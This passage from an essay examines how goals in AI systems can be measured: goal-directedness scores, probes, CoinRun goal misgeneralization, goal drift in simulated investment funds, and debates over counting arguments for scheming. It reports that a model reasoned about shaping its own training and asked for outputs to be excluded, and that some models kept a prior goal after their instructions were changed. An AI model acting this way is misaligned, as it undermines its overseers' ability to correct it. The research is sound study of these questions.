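One remedy is to judge each move against the maze as the model seems to represent it. Arghal and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. In mazes that the model could see in full, their best probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 to 76% of squares. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but it located walls much less accurately. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been optimal in the decoded maze.

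This suggests that the model often headed sensibly for a slightly wrong place, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With only four possible moves, some mistakes will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real mazes, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps. Allowing several candidate positions for the model and the goal put the decoded maps ahead, but more candidates also make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

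A second type of probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activity before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about later moves, though a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

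Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take another approach and compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with its abilities − random return)

A model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if that isn't very well, and a model that acts at random scores 0. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Suppose also that when the model only has to measure blocks, it is accurate enough that its towers could average 17 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

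In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models and found that most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor tower without doing so.

In one task, the model had to build two towers of similar height while the researchers replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of the status updates. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1 because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but no better than the others at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order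 on every task. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers made a tower collapse partway through and watched whether the model rebuilt it.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a low score has more than one explanation. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, and that goal would favour stopping the measurements sooner. The formula measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt. It can also be stated without any special vocabulary of purpose, since every term in it is an expected return.

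Some proposals for governing AI also test whether a system's goal persists. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's "purpose" partly by whether its goal survives ambiguity and attempts to redirect it. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets a 1, one step above a purely reactive system. The grades are meant as thresholds for managing risk, so it matters whether they measure a property of the system or of the test.

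### Objections from absent cheese, vague goals and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. Their simplest example is a maze without cheese. Every way of behaving there is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so MEG gives the mouse a score of 0. They object that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so the mouse is as goal-directed as it could be.

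This objection matters little if MEG measures evidence. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so testing for that goal requires a maze with cheese in it.

Their objection about vague goals is more serious. We can ask whether cream cheese would do, or whether the mouse would still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. We could answer each question with a suitable disturbance, but there is always another question. An example comes from experiments by MacDermott and colleagues, who calculated the best policy for reaching a target area, then enlarged the area from one square to as many as four. The best policy always went to the nearest squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone, although the reward covered the whole area.

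One of their theorems makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese. Then its score for pursuing some outcome involving cheese must be at least as high as for pursuing some outcome involving hunger. A mouse that eats only to end its hunger will therefore look at least as interested in cheese as in ending its hunger. To tell the two goals apart, we have to break the link between cheese and hunger, for example by feeding the mouse first.

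Other agents cause a third problem. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, and MEG assumes a causal diagram without such loops. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. We could treat a second mouse that follows a fixed rule as part of the maze, but that doesn't help when both mice adapt to each other. Language models and the people or models they work with often adapt to each other in this way.

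Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network would settle the matter. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which they criticise, counts a policy as goal-directed if it is more likely to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from picking a policy at random. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on language models' internal activity to identify whether fine-tuning had scored every token or only a few random ones. The classifier also worked on models trained with a different dataset. In reply, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their probes could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned.

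The two results are compatible. Many different settings of the weights can do the same job, so a goal is hard to identify from raw weights, and internal activity may be easier to interpret. But distinguishing two ways of scoring tokens is much less than detecting a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard hold that these measures capture only how well a model fits a system. Their view resembles one that Bedau rejects, that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Undiscovered forms of life presumably have goals that interest nobody, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. These objections don't apply to Rajcic and Søgaard's view, because a model can fit a system whether or not anyone cares. Once we have chosen the outcomes, the alternatives and the test mazes, the score of 0.19 is as objective as any other statistic. Anyone who reduces purpose to loss still has to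 account for the choice of mazes.

### What robustness requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent can keep its regret low under a wide enough range of changes to its environment only if it has learned a causal model of that environment. Regret is how far the agent's average utility falls short of the best it could have got. A causal model describes what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together.

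The proof works by reading the model off the agent's choices. Suppose a keeper hides cheese on the left with probability p and otherwise on the right, and the mouse has to pick a side without looking. We tell the mouse that, with probability q, we will put the cheese on the right whatever the keeper did. The chance that the cheese is on the left is now (1 − q)p. A mouse that always chooses best goes left while this is above one half, so it switches sides when

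q = 1 − 1/(2p)

If we vary q and see the mouse switch at 0.375, we can work out from its choices that p is 0.8.

To see why the model must be causal, suppose that a bell rings on three days out of four. The cheese is on the left on 80% of the days when the bell rings and 40% of the days when it doesn't, or 70% of days overall. The keeper may listen to the bell before hiding the cheese, or he may hide the cheese first and the bell may depend on where he put it. The records would look the same either way. Now suppose we ring the bell ourselves and tell the mouse. If the keeper listens to the bell, the chance of finding the cheese on the left becomes 80% and the best mouse switches at q = 0.375. If he doesn't, the chance stays at 70% and it switches at 0.29. A mouse that chooses well must have learned which account is true, and it could not have learned this from the records alone.

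We can infer p less exactly from an imperfect mouse. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and the mouse's regret is never more than 0.05, a switch at 0.375 shows only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. Conversely, they prove that an agent with a good causal model can work out a low-regret policy for any utility function over the same environment.

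The theorem has strict conditions. It covers changes to every relevant variable in the environment, and the agent knows which change has occurred. It also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the surroundings that determine its utility. The hiding game meets this last condition, but a maze does not, because every move changes where the mouse is. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals on instruction. It also shows that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead need not learn how its actions change the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve chance and that the agent can only partly observe.

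"Learning a causal model" here means that the policy contains the same information as the model. The agent need not consult anything like a map. An enormous table with the right choice for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a robust mouse plans.

A causal model also does not show what goal an agent has. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function and recover the agent's knowledge of the world. By their converse theorem, a mouse that avoids cheese could use the same knowledge just as well as one that seeks it. Robustness therefore requires more than memorised moves, but the additional requirement is information about the environment, not a purpose.

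### Robustness as a loss over many environments

We can write robustness as a loss. Let E be a family of mazes, and let the regret of a policy in a maze be the best possible return there minus the return that the policy earns. Then the

worst-case regret = max over mazes e in E of [ best return in e − return of the policy in e ]

is low only if the policy does well throughout the family. A trainer who cares less about rare failures could use the average regret instead. Either way, the objective consists of a reward function and a set of environments, and a programmer could use it without hearing the word "goal". Nagel's two marks fit into the same formula. Different starting points and disturbances along the way are just more members of E.

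A low training loss in one maze doesn't imply a low worst-case regret. If getting the cheese is worth 1, the mouse that always turns left has a regret of 0 when the cheese is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that adding a few mazes with the cheese on the right may not be enough if training lowers only the average, so they study training that targets the worst case.

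If we know that a mouse has almost no regret in any maze in E, we can predict that it will reach the cheese in all of them, and adding that it wants the cheese doesn't improve the prediction. Robustness over E therefore reduces to a loss for explanation as well as specification. But this loss measures how the trained mouse performs across many mazes. The loss recorded during training, in one maze or a few similar ones, is a different quantity and doesn't support the same prediction. The claim that a goal is "just a loss" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which loss is meant.

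A defender of telos can still ask how we choose E, since no system is robust to everything, and even the left-turner is perfectly robust if E contains only mazes with the cheese on the left. A purpose helps us choose. If the mouse is for finding cheese, it should still succeed when we rotate the maze or move the cheese, and a key should stop mattering when there is no door. A bare list of mazes wouldn't explain why these tests belong together. The sceptic can correctly reply that a rule for generating mazes, together with a reward of 1 at the cheese, explains it just as well, but the designers had to know what the mouse was for before they could write the rule.

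The same formula helps us identify what a trained system pursues. In the training mazes, the mouse that Langosco and colleagues describe has the same low regret under two reward functions, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". Once E includes mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse has low regret for the corner and high regret for the cheese, which is good reason to call the corner its goal. The network that Mini and colleagues examined heads for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so its regret isn't low across all of E under either reward function. We can then look for a more complicated reward function under which it is, or settle for a rule about distances that predicts the network's choices without naming a goal.

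## Goals that persist across contexts

Besides the corner-seeking mouse, Langosco and colleagues trained a better-known agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the run, and nothing else earned reward. The game generated 100,000 different training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

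The policies "get the coin" and "go right" behave identically in training, as do seeking the cheese and seeking the corner, so any loss calculated from their runs is the same for both policies in each pair. Another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not distinguish them.

To find out whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

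The agent's success rate would have been a poor guide to this. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had half learned to seek the coin.

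Every training level ended at a wall, so the agent could also have learned "go to the wall" instead of "go right". To distinguish the two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time.

One part of the network chose the moves, and another, the critic, estimated future reward and helped train the first. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. Although both parts had learned from the same runs and the same reward, the first favoured going right while the critic favoured being at the wall.

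### Whether better data settles it

A sceptic can reply that the training levels were badly chosen. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of them, the agent became much better at seeking it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent could then find coins anywhere. Both remedies change the data but not the reward, and both can be described without reference to a purpose.

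The success of the 2% remedy is also evidence about inductive bias. If 2,000 of the 100,000 levels have a misplaced coin, "get the coin" fits all of them, but so does "get the coin in these 2,000 levels and go right everywhere else". There are vast numbers of such patchwork policies, so someone who only counted the policies that fit would expect training to find one of them. Training found something much closer to "get the coin". The sceptic can fairly attribute this to a bias towards simpler policies, although nobody had a formula for the bias that would have predicted that 2% would be enough. In the cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2% was not enough.

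The reply is that new data can distinguish only between possible goals that somebody has thought to separate. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that its position could not become the goal. When they then offered the mouse a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Trainers who had learned from CoinRun to vary the position would still not have known whether their mouse was seeking lines or yellow things. They could easily add red lines to the training mazes, but only once somebody had realised that colour might be the goal.

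How serious this is depends on what stays the same across the mazes. Suppose that 1,023 rival goals fit the training data as well as the intended one, and that each new maze has an even chance of ruling out any particular rival. Ten new mazes would leave about one rival, and 20 would probably leave none. The designers don't need to list the rivals, because random variation also removes goals that nobody thought of, but it cannot remove a rival that depends on something that never varies.

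However much training levels vary, they are all used for training, so the policy "get the coin during training and go right afterwards" fits every possible set of them, as long as the agent can tell the difference. The agents in CoinRun had no way to represent such a policy, but a language model might. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reported for the safety lab Apollo Research that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could help a model keep goals that they don't want. OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including requests to leave some of its outputs out of training.

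### Keeping an assigned goal

Developers can tell a language model its goal when they deploy it, but the model may not stick to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their *Technical Report* on "goal drift", put models in charge of a fictional investment fund and gave them a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. As the simulated quarters passed, the models received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, profit, without any instruction to switch.

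The drift score is the fall in the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without such pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a plainly worded prompt, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when they were told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were told to minimise emissions. Because they drifted in both directions, a hidden preference for one of the goals cannot fully explain the drift. All four drifted less when the prompt called the goal their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore the other. With that wording, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

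Models improved quickly on this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with models released up to late 2025. Under the same kind of pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

In the next test, the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, and they could see its past decisions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

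Describing Qwen3-235B as an agent that wants to maximise profit correctly predicts that it will hold out against 30 steps of hostile emails, but not that it will copy a predecessor's mistakes. The training task makes the copying less surprising, since pretraining rewards a model for continuing the patterns in its context. Arike and colleagues had already found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the text got longer. But we couldn't have predicted from the training task alone that GPT-5.1 would recover and Qwen3-235B would not.

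The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Some models that seemed to drift had kept investing new money correctly but had not sold the fund's old holdings. GPT-5-mini, which had been imperfect at pursuing the goal, became consistent when the prompt specified that the whole budget, including those holdings, had to serve it. Part of its apparent drift had therefore been a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

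In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on maximising profit. The researchers count this as drift because the assigned goal had changed, but by Nagel's standard of persistence, these were the models whose goal persisted. We can't tell from the investments alone which description is better, because "drift" compares what the system pursues with what somebody wants it to pursue.

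This makes testing difficult in practice. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that evaluators have no standard criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation. An agent that reorders its priorities after new intelligence arrives is adapting, while one that pursues a mistaken reading of its commander's intent has drifted. An evaluator sees both agents change their behavior and needs to know the mission's purpose to tell which one has gone wrong.

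Longer tasks can also reveal differences between goals that shorter tasks do not. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from software repositories, while a separate program checked the count. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition with a target of 100. "Collect as many as I was asked for" and "collect until it looks like enough" lead to the same result on a short task, much as going for the coin and going for the right-hand wall did. The agents may instead have had the right goal and lost count, which would be a failure of skill.

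### Preferences that nobody assigned

A model might also have goals that nobody gave it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a life. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a model in which the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

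Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the amount of noise in that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average utility is one unit higher than B's and the square root is 1, the model picks A 84% of the time. If the model picked A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of utilities would fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge in them.

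Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that these utilities stayed stable under translation into seven languages, rewording and changes of layout. But such changes do not alter the task. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task at all.

The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed across settings, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For the typical pair, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing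 one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing the video script and in none in the other three settings.

In a separate test, the models compared countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%. A preference can therefore stay the same under every rewording and still change with the task the model is doing.

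That needn't mean that the models lack a stable goal. A writer who wants to please each audience would also favour different things on Reddit and in a school essay, and "write what suits this reader" might describe the models' goal in all five settings. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers its user expects. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) raise the related possibility that the preferences belong to whichever character the model is playing. Either account could be right, but each has to predict the model's choices in a new setting before it explains anything.

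Most of these choices had no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose a short or a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Models chose the short version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even for the same amount of text, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

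In another experiment, Wang and colleagues first let models write about anything they liked, then constructed questions that would call for that kind of writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine categories of real questions from Quora. Behaviour in one setting predicted choices in another, as a defender of telos would hope. The comparison isn't clean, because a language model wrote the constructed questions and people wrote the others. Models also preferred well-written questions in general, so part of the effect may come from style.

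More capable models were also less likely to choose in cycles, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. But some weaker models tended to choose whichever option was in a certain position, which can produce cycles even when a model has no preference among the options themselves. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position biases, the trend weakened a little for questions, and no clear trend remained for occupational tasks.

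Trhlik and colleagues found that context had the least effect on the small Llama-3.1-8B and the most on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that capable models are more coherent, which measured consistency within one setting. A capable model may be more consistent in each setting and also more responsive to the differences between settings.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether preferences carry over. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models, which correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low.

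If the models wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, they should have worked harder for them. But judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better or worse work than this. Judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to make an effort, and 40.5% of the time when it included a promise to fund something harmful. This suggests that the models' own ranking of the outcomes didn't affect their work, even though the text of the promise could.

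Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Saying that a model prefers A to B therefore seems to describe its choices and recommendations well, but not how hard it works.

### When a goal-description is worth having

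We could judge whether a description like "it wants the coin" is useful by counting how many bits it saves when we record an agent's choices. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options. Listing them takes 20 bits, one for each choice. If we agreed beforehand on eight goals the agent might have, naming one of them takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the agent departs from that goal once, we also have to say where, which takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, for a total of about 7.3.

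In general, with k exceptions, the description takes 3 + log₂ C(20, k) bits, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 choices are exceptions:

| Exceptions | Bits needed | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 20.5 | −0.5 |

These figures leave out the few bits needed to state the number of exceptions. Stating the goal does not shorten the description of an agent that departs from it half the time.

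We have to list the possible goals before seeing the choices. If we could invent a goal afterward, we could always find one that fit every choice, but we would be picking from over a million possible patterns of 20 choices, so naming the goal would take 20 bits. The same problem arises with a loss invented to fit the mouse that walks in circles. An agent that always does the opposite of its supposed goal also has a short description, as it did under MEG, so we have to check the direction as well as the number of bits saved.

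A goal-description has to save more bits than simple rules that mention no goal. Saving bits compared with a bare list of actions isn't enough, because "always turn left" does that too. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau's method to compare two accounts of artificial paths across a grid. In one, the agent was heading for some square, and in the other, it had a fixed response to the type of square in front of it. They scored each account by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower was better.

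For the agent with the wrong goal, which headed for the place where the target used to be, the goal account scored 14.1 and the fixed-response account 30 (lower is better). The goal account did slightly worse, at 72 against 69, for the agent that had memorised one route and wandered at random after starting somewhere else. This calculation soon becomes impractical outside such small worlds, and it is hard to decide which candidate goals to include.

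Even a goal from a fixed list can fit by luck. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin will agree with any particular goal on at least 15 of 20 choices about 2% of the time. With eight unrelated goals to try, the chance that at least one fits that well is about 15%. Describing the choices by that goal would appear to save 3.1 bits, but the goal would match only about half of the agent's next 20 choices. We can guard against this by requiring the goal to fit choices that we did not use to pick it.

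Those choices also have to come from new contexts. Twenty more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right would support "get the coin" and "go right" equally. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Watching it whine on more evenings won't settle this, but seeing how it responds to an openly sceptical owner might. If it goes on whining, it is probably following a habit. Smith and colleagues argue that language models need similar tests, and warn that there may sometimes be no definite answer about what a model's goals and beliefs are.

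The goal "go right" passes such a test. Langosco and colleagues proposed it after seeing the agent run past the coin, and it then correctly predicted the agent's behavior in all 114 encounters with the permeable wall, while "go to the wall" failed every time.

A comparable result exists for the beliefs of language models, but not for their goals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision under a stated rule. For example, one rule was to test the patient if the chance of disease was above one third, and another was to treat missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who maximises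 expected utility would make the same decisions under both rules.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain each model's answers about a case with a single number z, its degree of belief. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, they used

logit P(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], and α and β are the same for every way of phrasing the decision. With a positive β, a model is more likely to act the further its belief is above the threshold. Keeping the formula this simple is essential, because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour at all in one number. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to two ways of phrasing the decision predicted answers to a third, and one fitted to two fields predicted answers in the remaining one. It did much less well for weaker models.

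A test of goals could follow the same plan, with an inferred goal in place of the inferred belief. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a step in this direction by comparing the preferences that researchers intended models to have with preferences inferred from the models' behaviour. The inferred preferences predicted held-out decisions better, even after the researchers allowed for mistakes in both cases. So a purpose inferred from a model's behaviour can predict its next decision better than the purpose someone assigned to it.

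Zhou and Ackerman's results show why the new decisions should include more than one kind. A ranking that predicts 94% of choices between outcomes saves about 0.7 bits per choice, so the total saved soon exceeds the bits needed to write the ranking down. The same ranking predicts which of two pieces of work is better only 51.2% of the time, which saves less than a thousandth of a bit per comparison.

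## Whether a goal is a cause inside the network or a summary of its behaviour

"Go right" predicts what the CoinRun agent will do, but the prediction could be right for two different reasons. One part of the network might represent "right" while the rest computes how to get there. Or the network might have hundreds of separate learned responses, such as jumping at a ledge or running along flat ground, that together move the character right. In both cases, "go right" shortens a description of the agent's behaviour by the same number of bits.

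Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish two positions. Goal realism is the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental and behaviour follows from them. Realists tend to picture a "goal slot" separate from a "goal-achieving engine", so that changing what is in the slot would direct the same skills to a new end. Goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope defend, is the view that talk of goals is only a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum them up as a goal. Okasha's heuristic reading of the claim that a swallow flies south "to reach warmer climes" is similar.

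Belrose and Pope argue against the claim that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can later pursue ends of its own. Some people make this claim because a huge variety of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an honest AI needs fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope reply that the same counting would prove that networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so almost every function that fits the examples gets most of the other problems wrong. Yet networks trained this way do generalise.

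A realist could answer that counting arguments work for goals, though not for functions, because goals come earlier in the chain of causes. Belrose and Pope argue against goal realism to rule out this answer. Belrose later called that part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", meaning that their case against counting arguments doesn't depend on it.

### The cost of a separate goal

Belrose and Pope argue first that a goal slot is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal.

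We can estimate this roughly for a mouse in one fixed maze of 10 × 10 squares. If it only goes to the top-right corner, it can store the best move for each of the other 99 squares. There are four possible moves, so this takes 2 bits per square, or 198 bits in total. To reach any of the 100 squares this way, it would have to store 9,900 moves, or 19,800 bits.

But the mouse could store a map instead. There are 180 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring squares, so the map takes 180 bits, and a search program can use it to find a route to any target. The mouse then has to do more computation at every move. The map and search program have no advantage if the cheese stays in the corner throughout training, but if the cheese moves around, the big table needs more storage than they do.

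One commenter on the essay added that a system trained as a whole can still develop separate parts. Evolution shaped whole organisms, and they turned out very modular. So the argument gives a good reason not to expect a slot for a goal in a network with a single task, but a weaker one for language models, which people ask to do something different in almost every conversation. For example, the models Arike and colleagues put in charge of an investment fund pursued profit or lower emissions depending on the prompt.

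### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope argue that even if a network contains an objective, that objective may poorly describe what the whole system does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates the odds that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest odds.

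Suppose one proposal in 1,000 tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and the classifier rates this plan the safest. With N = 10, the planner's options include such a proposal about 1% of the time, so it nearly always arranges an operation. With N = 5,000, they include one 99.3% of the time, and patients almost never get their surgery. The inner objective is the same in both cases. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a larger N would produce plans to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because talk of cleaning and checking is much closer to what the classifier scores as safe.

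The example shows that "it minimises lawsuits" can be a bad summary of the planner's behaviour, but it doesn't support Belrose and Pope's claim that inner objectives are irrelevant, because the objective is still a cause of that behaviour. Someone who had only watched the planner at N = 10 would say that it arranges low-risk operations, and would be surprised by what happens at N = 5,000. Someone who had examined its internals and tested the classifier could have predicted the cleaning. And if a technician swapped in a classifier that estimates cost, the planner would start choosing cheap plans.

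Joe Carlsmith, the AI safety researcher whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope were criticising, replied with an example. When a man books a flight to New York because he wants to go there, he represents that goal and how the flight serves it, and both representations belong in any explanation of the booking. Carlsmith thought goal reductionism risked missing this. He also conceded that if AI models have goals only in some thinner sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis.

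Belrose and Pope also argue in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. But a thermostat's setting can't change either without changing when the heating comes on in some possible weather, and the setting still helps cause the heating to come on. Another commenter pointed out that a reductionist could just as well reduce goals to some mechanism inside the system.

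### Predicting goals from the training data

The reductionists' most practical claim is that they can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. If the data show people pursuing some goal and the model imitates the data well, its behaviour will look like the pursuit of a similar goal. Belrose and Pope extend this to reinforcement learning, which they also regard as a form of imitation. It makes the moves in better-than-expected runs more likely and the moves in worse ones less likely.

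This works well when the data favour one goal but fails when they favour two equally, as in CoinRun. Belrose and Pope admit they can't say which patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations. They add that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, whether or not there is a fact about what Fodor's frog is really snapping at. Commenters objected that a system may meet very different situations after training. One cited human birth rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China, although evolution favoured people who left descendants.

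Another commenter gave the example of an AI that plays chess. We could list what it does in every position we have seen, but "it is trying to win" is far shorter and also covers positions we haven't seen. A reductionist can accept this, since a good summary of behaviour should pass the bit-counting test. To find out whether the goal is also a cause, we have to look inside the network.

### Reading a goal and changing it

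Psychologists can distinguish goals from habits without looking inside the animal. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns where to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, researchers take this as evidence that it had a goal and not merely a habit. With a neural network, researchers can change the network's internal representation instead of the maze.

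Reading a representation is easier than changing it, but gives weaker evidence that the representation causes the network's behaviour. A probe may find information that the network doesn't use, and this applies to the maps and plans that Arghal and colleagues decoded.

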